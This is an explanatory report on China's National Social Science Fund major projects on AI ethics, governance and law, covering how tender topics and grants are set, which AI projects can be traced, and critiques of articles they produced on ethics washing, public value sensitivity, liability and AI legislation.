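# China's National Social Science Fund major projects on AI ethics, governance and law

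## How the fund's major projects are chosen and paid for

The National Social Science Fund of China (国家社会科学基金) supports research in the humanities and social sciences with money from the central government budget. Universities, party schools, academies of social sciences and the research departments of party, government and military bodies can hold its grants. The largest grants it awards by open tender are the major projects (重大项目), and since the late 2010s some of these have dealt with the ethics, governance and law of AI. A major project normally receives 600,000 to 800,000 yuan, or about 83,000 to 111,000 US dollars at the exchange rate of early 2025.

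A national leading group for philosophy and social sciences oversees the fund. Under its management measures, *国家社会科学基金管理办法* (2013), the group sets priorities, approves the budget and the plan of topics, and makes the final decision on every grant. The National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences (全国哲学社会科学工作办公室, "the National Office") runs the fund day to day. It takes in applications, organises expert review, monitors spending and arranges the assessment of finished research. Senior party officials also take a direct part. On 30 August 2026 Li Shulei, a Politburo member and head of the party's Propaganda Department, addressed the review meeting for that year's smaller grants, according to Xinhua's *2026年国家社科基金年度项目评审工作会议在京召开 李书磊出席并讲话* (2026).

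Those smaller grants, the annual projects (年度项目), make up most of the fund's awards. The 2026 round produced 6,065 of them: 444 key, 2,705 general and 2,350 youth projects, and 566 for the western regions (Zhang, *2026年国家社科基金年度项目立项名单公布*, 2026). Applicants write their own titles. For 2026 the National Office issued a list of priority directions but no topic guide by discipline, and Sun Yat-sen University's research office warned its staff against simply copying a direction as a title (*2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目新变化解析及常见问题释疑*, 2026). For major projects, by contrast, the National Office publishes the topics and teams then compete for them. Major projects also receive more money. Peking University's law school recorded 800,000 yuan for its 2021 major project, 350,000 for a key project and 200,000 for each general one (*2021年国家社科基金、教育部基金立项情况*).

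### From topic to award

Topics begin as suggestions from universities and research institutes. In January 2018 the office asked for suggestions in *关于征集2018年度国家社科基金重大项目选题的通知* (2018). Each key university under the Ministry of Education could send up to eight, while each institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and each leading provincial research unit could send up to three. Each suggestion needed an explanation of about 2,000 characters and could not duplicate a major grant that the fund or another national programme had already made. Experts then assessed the suggestions anonymously and voted on which to put out to tender.

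Anyone who suggested a topic had to agree to open competition for it, so having a suggestion accepted did not entitle them to the grant. It presumably did give them a head start, since the office encouraged well-known scholars to propose topics from their own long-standing work. A topic on AI ethics in a tender therefore shows that the fund's leadership was willing to pay for the subject, though someone else may have suggested it.

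The National Office issued its call for bids, *2018年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2018), six months after that request. Its latest main call whose terms are known is *2025年国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2025), dated 26 May 2025. The two calls compare as follows.

| | July 2018 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 364 | 315 |
| Winners per topic | normally one | normally one or two |
| Grant per project | usually 600,000–800,000 yuan | 600,000–800,000 yuan |
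| Term | about five years | usually three to five years |
| Wording of the title | bids must follow the published topics | fixed titles, plus starred "directions" under which teams write their own |
| Running grants that bar a chief expert | the fund's major and special projects; other major national grants | any project of the fund; other major national grants |

The grant amounts stayed the same for seven years while the rules around them changed. Up to two teams may now win grants on the same topic, so one title on a tender list can match more than one award. For directions marked with a star, the limit of two winners does not apply, and the funded title can differ from the published one.

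In 2025 the responsible institution (责任单位), the university or institute that would hold the grant, submitted the bid and named one chief expert (首席专家) to lead the team. The chief expert had to hold a full professorial title or a leading post at bureau level, a senior civil service rank, so officials as well as academics could compete. A chief expert could enter only one bid and could not also apply for an annual project that year. The plan could normally include up to five sub-projects, each under a leader of at least associate professorial rank. Bidders also submitted three representative publications and a statement of up to 300 characters on the problem they meant to solve.

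Teams had from 10 to 25 July to submit their bids online. Provincial offices then had until 1 August to check the bids, the bidders and their teams, and to forward the bids that passed. Three delegated bodies in Beijing share this work: the research departments of the Central Party School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the education ministry's department of social sciences. The National Office made institutions and bidders responsible for guarding "political direction" and "academic quality" before any bid reached it.

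After checking eligibility again, the National Office sends the bids to experts. The 2025 call gives little detail on this stage. Under the 2013 measures, specialists first review applications by correspondence, and a panel for the discipline then meets and votes. Political direction is the first criterion listed, before academic novelty, practical value and feasibility. Bidders may name reviewers they want to avoid (up to two under the 2025 call), and the National Office takes these requests into account at its discretion.

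The National Office then posts the proposed winners, usually for seven days, during which anyone may object in writing under their own name. It posted 158 proposed grants in a separate series on rare disciplines from 20 to 26 November 2026, as China Ningbo Net reported in *国家级冷门绝学研究立项名单公示* (2026). Under the 2013 measures, the leading group decides after the notice period. An unsuccessful applicant may ask once for a re-examination, but not on the grounds that they disagree with the experts' academic judgement.

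The whole process takes most of a year or longer. On 28 February 2025, Dalian University of Technology reported in *Professor Sun Xiaohua's Team Won the Bid for Major Project* (2025) that the National Office had "recently announced" the winners of the 2024 round. Funded work on a project with a 2024 approval number may therefore not have started until 2025.

It is not known how far the 2026 main round keeps the 2025 terms. The fund's education and arts branches, which the education and culture ministries run separately, have their own 2026 tenders. The arts branch offered 22 topics at the usual 600,000 to 800,000 yuan, according to *关于组织投标2026年国家社科基金艺术学重大项目的通知* (2026). The education branch also sets most of its topics, but it accepts applicants' own titles too and requires bidders to defend their plans orally, according to *2026年国家社会科学基金教育学重大项目选题指南* (2026). Larger changes may follow, since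 the August meeting that Li Shulei addressed called for deeper "systemic reform" of the fund, though Xinhua's account gives no details.

### Money, checks and the final grade

A winning team has 30 days to draw up a budget. Under the fund's financial rules, *国家社会科学基金项目资金管理办法*, direct costs include books, data, travel, publishing and assistants' pay, and grant holders must strictly control equipment purchases. The institution may take overheads of up to 40 per cent of the first 500,000 yuan and 30 per cent of the next band, or up to 290,000 yuan on a grant of 800,000 yuan.

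If the assessors rate the finished project "excellent", the ceiling on overheads for the same grant rises to 450,000 yuan, more than half of the total. The institution may spend all of the overheads on performance pay for researchers. The National Office also holds back part of the grant until the project passes.

The National Office carries out a mid-term review two years after the award. Under the 2025 call, it can give more money to projects that are going well, have plenty of interim results and face a large funding gap. In 2018 it offered extra money only for long, expensive projects such as big databases.

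The National Office's *国家社科基金重大项目鉴定结项工作细则（试行）* (2020) sets out the procedure for assessing and closing projects. Usually five experts of full professorial rank assess the work online. None may come from the responsible institution or the project team, or be a relative, teacher or former student of the chief expert, and at most two may come from the same province. They judge political direction as well as academic quality. The National Office combines their opinions into a grade of excellent, good, pass or fail. A team that fails can revise and resubmit, but if the work still falls short, the National Office ends or cancels the project. Some projects can skip the assessment, including those with two or more interim results that senior officials have endorsed and government bodies have adopted.

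Three provisions of the 2013 measures affect what outsiders can later see of a project:

- Grant holders must acknowledge the fund in whatever they publish. This is where the funding notes in Chinese journal articles come from.
- The final product, often a book, may appear in public only after it has passed the assessment. Interim articles come out years earlier.
- Interim results that touch on state secrets or "important sensitive questions" need the office's approval before publication. If results have serious political problems, the office cancels the grant, recovers the money and bars the project leader from applying for five years.

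A short publication list is weak evidence that a team has done little, especially for a recent project. Peking University's 2021 major project, for example, had until 31 December 2026 to finish its book.

### Approval numbers and the special series

Every grant has an approval number (批准号). The first two digits give the year of the round, and the letters after them show the type of grant. Nankai University's 2018 awards, which its research office listed in *社科简讯* (2018), cover most of the types. Its three major projects have numbers such as 18ZDA163. By 2021, major projects also had numbers in the form 21&ZD199. In annual projects, the first letter shows the grade (A for key, B for general, C for youth) and the next two show the discipline, so 18BFX135 is a general project in law (法学, *faxue*).

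Nankai also had four grants with a V in the number, such as 18VZL017, worth 600,000 to 800,000 yuan each. They belong to special series on themes that the leadership has set, including the interpretation of Xi Jinping's political thought. Their Chinese name, 重大研究专项项目 ("major special research projects"), and their funding are similar to those of the major projects, but they are a different type of grant. Nankai lists them separately, and the National Office names the two types side by side in its 2025 call. Grant holders do not always make this distinction. The Longmen Grottoes research institute counted a special grant of this kind as its entry in the fund's "major" category, as Wang and Liu reported in *龙门石窟研究实现国家社科基金主要类别全覆盖* (2026).

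This report counts a grant for interpreting the decisions of a party plenum only if the National Office awarded it as a major project (重大项目) rather than a special research project. It also excludes commissioned grants (重大委托项目), because they are awarded without an open tender. Nankai's commissioned grant, number 18@ZH026, was worth two million yuan.

### Other funders with similar names

The Ministry of Education has its own major projects, which are open only to universities. They are easy to mistake for the fund's because they are also led by a chief expert and their grants can be similar in size. Nankai and Peking University each recorded one at 800,000 yuan. The ministry's projects can be distinguished by the letters JZD in their project numbers, as in 21JZD032.

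The National Natural Science Foundation, a separate body, also uses the name 重大项目. In August 2026 it invited proposals for major projects in information science, according to ScienceNet's *基金委征集2027年信息科学领域重大项目立项建议* (2026). It also supports some economics and management research, so a social scientist may hold its grants. In Nankai's list, the foundation's grant numbers contain only digits. Its AI money goes largely to technical work. The foundation's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists topics from the theory of deep learning to virtual cells, and the largest projects receive 8 to 12 million yuan each in direct costs.

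The fund's grants are small compared with the state's spending on AI technology. In its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), the science ministry planned 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. If the fund had awarded 800,000 yuan for each of its 364 topics that year, it would have spent about 291 million yuan across all disciplines.

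## The AI topics put out to tender and the projects funded

The number of tender topics (招标选题) that mention artificial intelligence by name rose from 2 in 2018 to 14 in 2025, although the National Office offered fewer topics overall. The office attaches a numbered list of titles to each call for bids. The latest known list is *2025年国家社科基金重大项目招标选题* (2025). The following counts show how many titles contain 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") in the lists for 2018, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025.

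| Year | Topics offered | Titles with 人工智能 | Share of all topics | On ethics, governance or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 364 | 2 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2021 | 335 | 2 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 2022 | 343 | 4 | 1.2% | 1 |
| 2024 | 375 | 14 | 3.7% | 6 |
| 2025 | 315 | 14 | 4.4% | 7 |

The last column involves some judgement. It leaves out, for example, a 2024 topic on AI's effects on the Chinese economy and society, and a 2025 topic on how AI-made content affects the outlook of young people. Both titles also include the word "countermeasures" (对策), so a broader count could include one more topic in each of those years.

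Most of the growth came between 2022 and 2024. The wording of the lists fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. No title in the three earlier lists mentions generative AI, while two in the 2024 list do and two more mention large models. The 2023 list would narrow down the timing, but its number of AI titles is unknown. The 2023 call offered 317 topics, mostly in basic theory, and its list opens with party thought and party history. One of the early titles is a critique of "digital imperialism" that also covers China's voice in international digital governance. The counts for 2019 and 2020 are also missing, although the office funded a project on AI ethics in the 2020 round.

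A search for one phrase catches titles in which AI is marginal, such as a 2018 topic on building a language corpus from people with mental disorders, meant to serve brain science and AI. It also misses titles that use related terms. Eight of the 2025 titles use 数智, a blend of "digital" and "intelligent" that covers AI along with data and automation, compared with three in 2024 and none in 2018 or 2021. Interest in the wider subject has therefore grown by more than the table shows.

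The available evidence for 2026 does not show which AI topics, if any, the main tender for major projects contained, because it covers only other parts of the fund. The arts branch's list includes a topic on the ethical norms and cultural security of generative AI in the arts. The priority directions for the smaller annual projects include "AI development and governance" and "science and technology ethics".

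### The topics on ethics, governance and law

The 17 entries in the table's last column contain 15 different titles, because the National Office put two of the 2024 topics out to tender again in 2025.

| Year and number on the list | Topic | Chinese title | Award traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: 307 | Journalism ethics and regulation in the age of AI | 人工智能时代的新闻伦理与法规 | none |
| 2021: 55 | Philosophy of responsible AI and its practice | 负责任的人工智能及其实践的哲学研究 | 21&ZD063 |
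| 2021: 319 | Technical norms for AI aimed at minors | 面向未成年人的人工智能技术规范研究 | none |
| 2022: 121 | Social impact and governance of commercial uses of AI | 人工智能商业化应用的社会影响与治理体系研究 | none |
| 2024: 139 | Legal questions in the development of new-generation generative AI | 新一代生成式人工智能发展的法治问题研究 | none |
| 2024: 184 | Social impact and risk governance of big data, the internet and AI | 大数据、互联网和人工智能发展的社会影响与风险治理研究 | Shi Qian's project |
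| 2024: 185 | Communication risks of generative AI and their governance | 生成式人工智能传播风险及综合治理研究 | none |
| 2024: 216 | Effects of AI-made content on public opinion, and their governance | 人工智能生产内容对舆论生态的挑战、影响与治理研究 | none |
| 2024: 134; 2025: 254 | The challenge of AI deepfakes to criminal justice, and responses | 人工智能“深度伪造”对刑事司法的挑战及应对研究 | none |
| 2024: 315; 2025: 163 | Trends in international AI governance, and policy responses | 人工智能国际治理趋势及对策研究 | none |
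| 2025: 23 | Ethics of intellectual property under AI-driven change | 人工智能技术变革下知识产权伦理问题研究 | none |
| 2025: 25 | Value alignment of generative AI | 生成式人工智能的价值观对齐研究 | none |
| 2025: 225 | Content safety risks of generative AI and the system for regulating them | 生成式人工智能内容安全风险挑战与监管制度研究 | none |
| 2025: 226 | International comparison of how the main developed countries govern big data and AI | 主要发达国家大数据和人工智能治理的国际比较研究 | none |
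| 2025: 257 | Copyright law when AI drives creative work | 人工智能驱动创作背景下的著作权法研究 | none |

The lists have no discipline headings, but neighbouring titles usually belong to the same field, so a topic's position suggests who the National Office expected to bid. The one relevant topic of 2018 is among the journalism titles. Of the two in 2021, one is among the philosophy titles and the other is at the end of the journalism group. By 2025 the topics had spread across more fields, with intellectual property ethics and value alignment listed under philosophy, content safety and the foreign comparison under politics, and deepfakes and copyright under law.

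Value alignment (价值观对齐) means making an AI system's behaviour agree with chosen human values. The term is standard in AI safety research, much of which is technical, but this title is listed under philosophy, which suggests that the office wanted work on the values themselves. The title does not specify whose values. None of the 36 AI titles in the five lists mentions loss of human control over AI or catastrophic risk, though a team could study either under a broad heading such as "risk governance".

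Several of the other 2025 topics are closer to the day-to-day work of regulators and courts. The topic on content safety covers both the risks and the regulatory system. In Chinese regulation, the term includes politically prohibited material as well as false or harmful material. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, can be used to commit crimes and as false evidence in criminal cases. The copyright topic is broad enough to include the two main disputes in that area, over training on protected works and over who, if anyone, owns what a model produces.

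The two repeated topics, on deepfakes and international governance, reappeared in 2025 with the same wording. There may have been no good enough bid for them in 2024. If the 2018 rule against duplicating existing major grants still applied, a repeat would suggest that the topic had not been awarded. But more than a dozen other titles also reappeared word for word, on subjects from Shang civilisation to inflation policy, so the office may reuse topics it still considers important.

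Some closely related topics never use the phrase 人工智能. The 2025 list has three on algorithms:

- the legal system for algorithm governance (算法治理的法律制度研究, no. 246);
- improving the rules for managing platform algorithms (健全平台算法管理制度研究, no. 195);
- the effects of big-data algorithms on political security, and their governance (大数据算法对政治安全的影响分析及治理研究, no. 224).

Earlier lists have similar cases. A 2024 topic covered the social impact and governance of algorithms "in the intelligent age", and a 2022 topic covered ways to guide "algorithm culture". In 2018, the office listed a topic on guiding the values of information in the "intelligent age", directly before the one on journalism ethics. Anyone looking for the fund's work on recommendation systems or automated decisions would need to include these topics.

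The seven 2025 topics on AI ethics, governance and law involve modest sums. None has the star that marks an open-ended direction, so each could normally have one or two winners. If the office awards every topic, the total would range from 4.2 million yuan, with one winner per topic at 600,000 yuan, to 11.2 million yuan (about 1.5 million US dollars), with two winners per topic at 800,000 yuan each. Adding the three algorithm topics would raise the range to between 6 and 16 million yuan.

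### The projects that can be traced

University announcements and funding notes in journal articles both link grants to people. An announcement may name the chief expert, which confirms who leads the project. A funding note gives the grant's title and number but not its leader, and any member of the team may cite the grant. So where only a funding note exists, the table marks the chief expert and institution as probable.

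| Approval number | Title | Chief expert | Responsible institution | Round | Kind of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20&ZD041 | Prevention of AI ethical risks (人工智能伦理风险防范研究) | probably Du Yanyong | probably Tongji University, Shanghai | 2020 | funding note |
| 21&ZD063 | Philosophy of responsible AI and its practice | probably Cheng Sumei | probably Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | 2021 | funding note; title also on the 2021 list |
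| unknown | Impact of AI on the transformation and upgrading of manufacturing, and the governance system | Xiao Jinghua | Sun Yat-sen University, Guangzhou | probably 2023 | university announcement |
| unknown | Social impact and risk governance of big data, the internet and AI | Shi Qian | Tongji University, Shanghai | probably 2024 | university announcement; title also on the 2024 list |
| 22VMG038 | unknown; field given as AI and military security | unknown | probably Peking University, Beijing | 2022 | laboratory web page; probably not a major project |

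Yang Jin and Du Yanyong (2025) acknowledge the oldest of these grants, 20&ZD041, in *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理*, an article on "ethics washing", the practice of making a product look more ethical than it is. Yang is a doctoral student at Tongji's School of Humanities, and Du is a distinguished professor there. A doctoral student could not meet the rank requirement for a chief expert, so Du is more likely than Yang to lead the project, but the leader could also be a colleague who is not an author of the article.

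The case for Cheng Sumei, a research fellow at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, is slightly stronger. Cheng is the sole author of *智能革命对人性的深度拷问* (2024), an essay on what intelligent machines mean for human nature, which names 21&ZD063 as its only funding. The project's title exactly matches topic 55 of the 2021 list. This is one of only two tender topics on AI ethics, governance or law that can be traced to an award.

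The other is Shi Qian's project at Tongji's School of Economics and Management. Tongji SEM's *Joint Inception Meeting for Major Projects of National Social Science Fund* (2025) names Shi as chief expert but gives no approval number. The project has the same title as topic 184 on the 2024 list, and nothing similar appears on the 2025 list. Li Yongkui's project, launched at the same meeting, also supports the 2024 date. It deals with frontier issues in China's governance of Belt and Road projects, which fits another 2024 topic on "frontier questions" in building the Belt and Road. Both 2024 topics carry a star. If the star meant the same as in 2025, both teams were free to write their own titles, and Li's did so while Shi's kept the published one. In that case, other teams may have won grants under Shi's topic with titles that no longer resemble it.

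Shi told the meeting that the project would study how society works in the digital age, trace how risks arise and spread, and look for new methods of governance. The reviewers included Meng Tianguang, a social scientist at Tsinghua University, and Yang Haijun, deputy director of Shanghai's cyberspace administration, the city's internet regulator. The leaders of the two grants' sub-projects, or their representatives, came from Tongji, four other universities and a research academy under the commerce ministry. The announcement is dated 11 December 2025, about ten months after the winners of the 2024 round became public, so the project is probably still in its early stages.

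Xiao Jinghua's project is a borderline case because its title includes a "governance system", but it mainly concerns AI's effects on manufacturing, and Xiao's team launched it at a business school. Sun Yat-sen University's *The Opening Ceremony and Argumentation Session for a Major Project* (2024) dates the launch to 31 March 2024, five months after the 2023 call. The 2022 list has no matching title, so 2023 is the most likely round.

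The Peking University grant, 22VMG038, is probably not a major project. *Major Project of National Social Science Fund* (2023), a web page of a laboratory at the School of International Studies, calls it one and gives its field but not its full title or leader. However, the V in the grant number suggests a special research project. The table includes the grant because the page could mislead anyone searching for major projects on AI.

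### The topics without a traceable winner

No winner has been traced for 13 of the 15 titles, including all seven 2025 topics on AI ethics, governance and law. The value alignment topic is among them, so it is not known which team, if any, received the fund's money for it. No winner has been traced for the three algorithm topics of 2025 either.

The National Office did make awards in the 2025 round. Peking University's law school lists Yang Ming as the holder of 25&ZD230, on legal rules against unfair competition online, with a book, collected papers and a research report due by December 2029. Its title exactly matches topic 243 on the 2025 list. The school recorded no major project on AI that year. Its only grant from the fund with AI in the title was a general annual project led by Cao Zhixun, on the theory of litigation when courts use AI. Other institutions may well hold the missing grants.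 If their teams started as late as Shi's did, they would have had little time to publish anything with a funding note.

That explanation does not work for the older topics. A five-year project from the 2018 round should have ended by about 2024, and its articles should carry an approval number beginning with 18. The missing winner for journalism ethics is therefore better evidence that the records are scattered than that the office made no award. The same is true, though less strongly, of the 2021 topic on AI for minors and the 2022 topic on commercial uses.

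Law is the most conspicuous gap among the traced grants. None is at a law school, although the 2024 and 2025 lists include topics on the legal questions of generative AI, deepfakes, copyright and algorithm governance. Two of the four probable major projects come from philosophers and two from schools of management or business. Three are in Shanghai, including two in different schools of Tongji University, and the fourth is in Guangzhou. With so few cases, this pattern may reflect which institutions list their grants online more than where the fund's money goes.

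## What the projects have published

Funding notes link six journal articles on AI, all from 2024 to 2026, to grants that are or probably are major projects. One note lists grant 24&ZD135, on legal questions in the development of generative AI, which has the same title as topic 139 on the 2024 list. The National Office therefore made an award on that topic, and the traced grants now include one on law.

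### What a project owes and how to trace it

Bidders promise specific products, and major projects can require more of these than annual projects do. The fund's annual projects that Peking University Law School (2025) lists for 2025 each require only a monograph, while its major project on unfair competition also requires collected papers and a research report. The final product must take the form the bidder promised, according to a guide to closing grants from the Central University of Finance and Economics, *纵向科研项目结项要求及材料清单汇总* (2025).

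Until a project closes, articles are its main visible output. Not all of them can be found through funding notes, because the same guide exempts articles in newspapers and foreign journals from acknowledging the fund. A search could therefore miss work that a team published in English. Policy reports are even harder to find, because the university treats any result that a provincial or ministerial leader has endorsed as classified.

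A funding note is also weak evidence of what a grant paid for, because authors often acknowledge several grants without saying which work each one supported. Under Xiamen University's handbook for chief experts, *国家社会科学基金重大项目结项手册* (2023), an article counts as a project's interim result only if its authors name that project alone. The Central University of Finance and Economics sets no such condition, so practice may differ between universities.

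A grant called a "major project" may not come from the fund. *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025), an article on AI legislation by Mei Xiaying, a law professor in Beijing, acknowledges a "major project" grant from the Ministry of Education (22JJD820016). Mei's other grant (24VRC055) comes from the fund's programme for leading scholars rather than its major projects.

### Ethics washing

In their article on ethics washing, Yang and Du acknowledge only 20&ZD041, the project on preventing ethical risks from AI, and the article closely fits the project's subject. They take the idea of ethics washing from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who modelled it on "greenwashing", or exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

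Yang and Du describe the practice as a sequence in which a company faces an ethical problem, takes an action that does not solve it, and then uses misleading information to make the action look effective. They identify two defining features, a hypocritical motive and a false appearance of ethics. One of their examples is a video platform whose executives supported climate policy while its algorithm recommended false information about climate change.

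They consider ethics washing harder to detect than greenwashing. Environmental protection is a widely accepted goal, whereas AI ethics has many competing sets of principles, and a company can pick whichever suits what it already does. Companies can also set up ethics committees whose procedures and effects outsiders cannot see.

Their explanation starts from the motives of four groups. Companies want profit, and the experts who supply ethical principles may want money or reputation. Consumers and regulators want safety and protection for people's rights. Outside conditions then make pretence attractive:

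- Doubts about whether ethical principles work give companies less reason to pay for real safeguards.
- Fear of AI increases the demand for reassurance.
- Companies know much more about their products than consumers and regulators do, and checking a company's claims is expensive.

On this account, consumers and regulators help cause ethics washing, because their demand for ethical products gives companies a reason to fake them.

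The deception does harm even before it is exposed, because it hides real risks and crowds out better remedies. For example, users who believe a false privacy promise may upload data they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Once the deception is exposed, people also lose trust in AI and in honest attempts to govern it.

Yang and Du propose a remedy with an external side, which deals with institutions, and an internal side, which deals with moral feeling. The external side consists of public education, disclosure of how companies design and test their products, help for consumers who need evidence, and third-party monitors. On the internal side, schools and the media would encourage realistic expectations of what AI ethics can achieve before any scandal occurs. After a scandal, victims would get psychological help, and public bodies would work to restore confidence.

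Yang and Du draw their evidence from press reports and earlier research. The cases they name are American or European, so the article gives little idea of how common the practice is in China. Their definition is hard to apply because it depends on motive, and an outsider can't easily tell a useless ethics committee set up in good faith from a sham. Mandatory testing could avoid this problem, since a regulator would not need to prove intent, but they do not specify any tests or penalties. They also want ethics researchers to have more say in governance, which is in some tension with their warning that such experts have interests of their own.

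### A survey of public attitudes

Zhang Xueyi, a philosopher at Southeast University in Nanjing, and two undergraduates there ran the only known survey connected with these grants. The survey, reported in *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析* (Zhang, Zhou and Zheng 2025), was meant to measure "value sensitivity", or people's ability to notice the ethical values at stake in a technology. The paper acknowledges three grants: the major project 21&ZD063, on the philosophy of responsible AI; an annual project on scientific understanding; and a university grant on the ethical risks of value-sensitive design in AI. The university grant matches the survey most closely, so it is unclear how much the major project contributed. Under Xiamen University's rule, the article would not count as one of the major project's interim results.

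The team collected 1,052 valid responses online in 2023. Women made up 50.7 per cent of the sample. About half of the respondents used AI often or daily, and 25.9 per cent rarely or never did. Respondents rated nine values:

- transparency
- algorithmic fairness
- job security
- clear responsibility when AI causes harm
- human agency
- emotional balance
- agreement between AI and human values
- information security
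- protection of the environment

The team also measured how widespread, important and lasting people considered the values at stake in AI. It treated these three measures as signs of a single underlying attitude that no question could measure directly.

A MIMIC model (multiple indicators, multiple causes) connects the two sets of answers. In its standard form it has two parts:

- sensitivity = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ₉x₉ + error
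- each indicator = λ × sensitivity + error

The x terms are the ratings of the nine values. Each γ estimates how strongly one rating is associated with overall sensitivity when the other eight are held constant, and each λ links sensitivity to one of the three indicators. The model fitted the data well by the usual measures, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.048, below the team's threshold of 0.08.

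Transparency had the largest standardised coefficient, followed by algorithmic fairness, job security, responsibility, human agency, emotional balance and agreement with human values. The coefficients for information security and the environment were not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these two values have not yet attracted wide public concern, and suggest that better data protection may have eased worries about information security.

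That conclusion does not follow from the model. A coefficient shows how well a rating predicts the overall score, not how much people care about the value. If nearly everyone cared about information security, its ratings would differ little between more and less sensitive people, and its coefficient could be close to zero. All nine values, including information security and the environment, had average ratings between 3.48 and 3.79 out of 5. The team offers its ranking as guidance for designers and ethics reviewers, who could wrongly give data protection a lower priority because of it.

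People aged 17 or under and those aged 56 or over scored higher than the two age groups in between, and scores rose with education. Neither gender nor working in an AI-related job made a significant difference. The team attributes the older group's high scores partly to worry about information security, which seems to conflict with its claim that the public shows little concern about it.

These findings are not a reliable guide to what the Chinese population thinks, because the team's sampling methods included choosing respondents by judgement, taking whoever was available and asking participants to recruit others. The team nevertheless considers the sample representative of the public. The survey can show associations among the people who answered, but these may be inflated because someone who gives high marks to everything will score high on both the predictors and the outcome. A single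 survey also cannot show that concern about transparency causes greater sensitivity.

### Human nature and intelligent machines

Cheng Sumei's 2024 essay is a more direct product of 21&ZD063. Cheng argues that intelligent machines are changing work so deeply that existing institutions and ethical norms no longer fit, and that people must rethink what they mean by "freedom", "labour" and "success". Gene editing and brain–computer interfaces bring technology into the body, while the internet, wearable devices and virtual worlds bring it into mental life. These changes raise questions about the limits of the body, dignity and the meaning of life. Cheng concludes that society needs a cultural environment that supports physical and mental growth and gives life more meaning.

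The argument is weakest where it moves from changing conditions to changing concepts. Machines may take over much paid work without changing what freedom is, as earlier machines did. Cheng could reply that labour has been so central to people's sense of worth that losing it would force a new account of success. That reply is plausible for success and labour, but less so for freedom.

If technology is remaking human beings, as Cheng holds, it is also difficult to use their present nature as a standard for deciding which changes to accept. Cheng describes the transition as a second process of becoming human, which suggests that people must partly choose what they become. Cheng then needs a way to choose between rival ideas of a good life, and a call to balance technological development with human values does not provide one.

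Cheng returned to the theme in *论智能时代科技与哲学的共同重生* (2025), arguing that AI undermines the foundations of traditional philosophy and that technology needs philosophy for direction. The article acknowledges a different major project, 24ZD320 (probably 24&ZD320 with the ampersand left out), whose title and leader are unknown.

Approval numbers seem to loosely follow the order of the tender list. Topic 139 in 2024 became 24&ZD135, and topic 243 in 2025 became 25&ZD230. This suggests that Cheng's grant belongs to a topic late in the 2024 list, but the match is too rough to identify which one. Cheng may not lead the project. If the 2024 call barred applicants with unfinished grants, as the 2018 and 2025 calls did, Cheng could lead both this project and 21&ZD063 only if the latter had already closed.

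### Liability and an AI statute

The legal articles make more specific proposals. In *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, Zhu (2026) asks who should pay when a generative model produces false information about a real person, such as an invented criminal record. The article acknowledges project 24&ZD135. Zhu Xiaofeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, may lead the project or belong to its team.

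Zhu finds Chinese law unclear about which interests it protects in such cases, which standard of fault applies and how a victim can prove causation. The proposal has three main parts:

- Courts should use tests such as how directly the output harmed someone to decide which interests the law protects.
- If the defendant is liable as a processor of personal information, the court should presume fault, and the defendant would have to disprove it. In other cases the victim should have to prove fault.
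- Courts should draw on both Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which sets fixed conditions for liability, and Article 998, which tells them to weigh factors such as the purpose and consequences of the conduct.

This division would help victims, because an outsider can rarely show what a developer did wrong. It would also make the definition of a "processor" decisive, and developers would have good reason to argue that they are not processors. Even with a presumption of fault, victims would still have to prove causation, which Zhu considers especially difficult.

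Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, examine AI legislation as a whole in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024). They acknowledge grant 23ZDA086, on improving the comprehensive governance of the internet. The grant number follows the format for major projects, but the grant's title repeats a phrase from the party's 2022 congress report, so it may belong to a special round on interpreting that congress.

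Xu and Zhang use the European Union's AI Act as a guide in proposing a Chinese statute with general principles followed by rules for particular uses. It would set clear safety limits without letting security concerns stifle innovation. Central and local regulators would share the work and adjust the rules to each setting. China would also consider international cooperation when writing its rules on jurisdiction.

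Chinese scholars disagree about whether China should have a dedicated AI law. Mei considers it too early, partly because law responds slowly to new technology. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, supports such a law and answers that objection by proposing that it contain only basic, abstract rules, which would not need rewriting each time the technology changes. Xu and Zhang's two-part design could work in a similar way if legislators kept the general part stable and revised the rest. Huanqiu (2026) reported that the justice ministry promised in 2026 to speed up research on comprehensive AI legislation.

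DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a well-documented draft statute, was written under a "Major National Condition Research Project" funded by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, not the National Social Science Fund.

### Finished books, grades and the newest grants

No finished monograph or final grade is known for any of the traced AI projects. The National Office publishes grades online under its rules for closing projects. The Central University of Finance and Economics wrote in December 2025 that exemptions for prizes or official endorsements do not in principle apply to major projects, so few should now go ungraded.

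Published books should also be recorded in a special collection, which the National Office set up with the China Version Library (中国版本图书馆), a national archive of publications, in *关于做好国家社会科学基金项目成果出版物登记报送工作的通知* (2020). For projects closed since 2020, grant holders must register the published book and send in three copies. The collection excludes any work that the office has barred from appearing in the fund's name.

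The lack of books may just be due to timing. If 20&ZD041 had a five-year term, its final product was due around the end of 2025, with assessment and publication to follow.

Zhu's March 2026 article is the only publication from that year traced to a major project on AI. No article is known from the 2025 awards, including any on value alignment. The education ministry and a Jiangsu provincial programme funded a paper on that subject by Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), who argue in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* that people may start adapting their own values to AI. They cite Yang and Du's work on ethics washing when describing how this begins.

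### Kinds of research

Three of the six articles are philosophical, two propose legal rules, and only Zhang's survey collects new data. Several large teams could be expected to produce far more than six articles, so this balance may change as more are found. The obvious place to look is CNKI, China's main database of academic journals, which allows searches by funding source.

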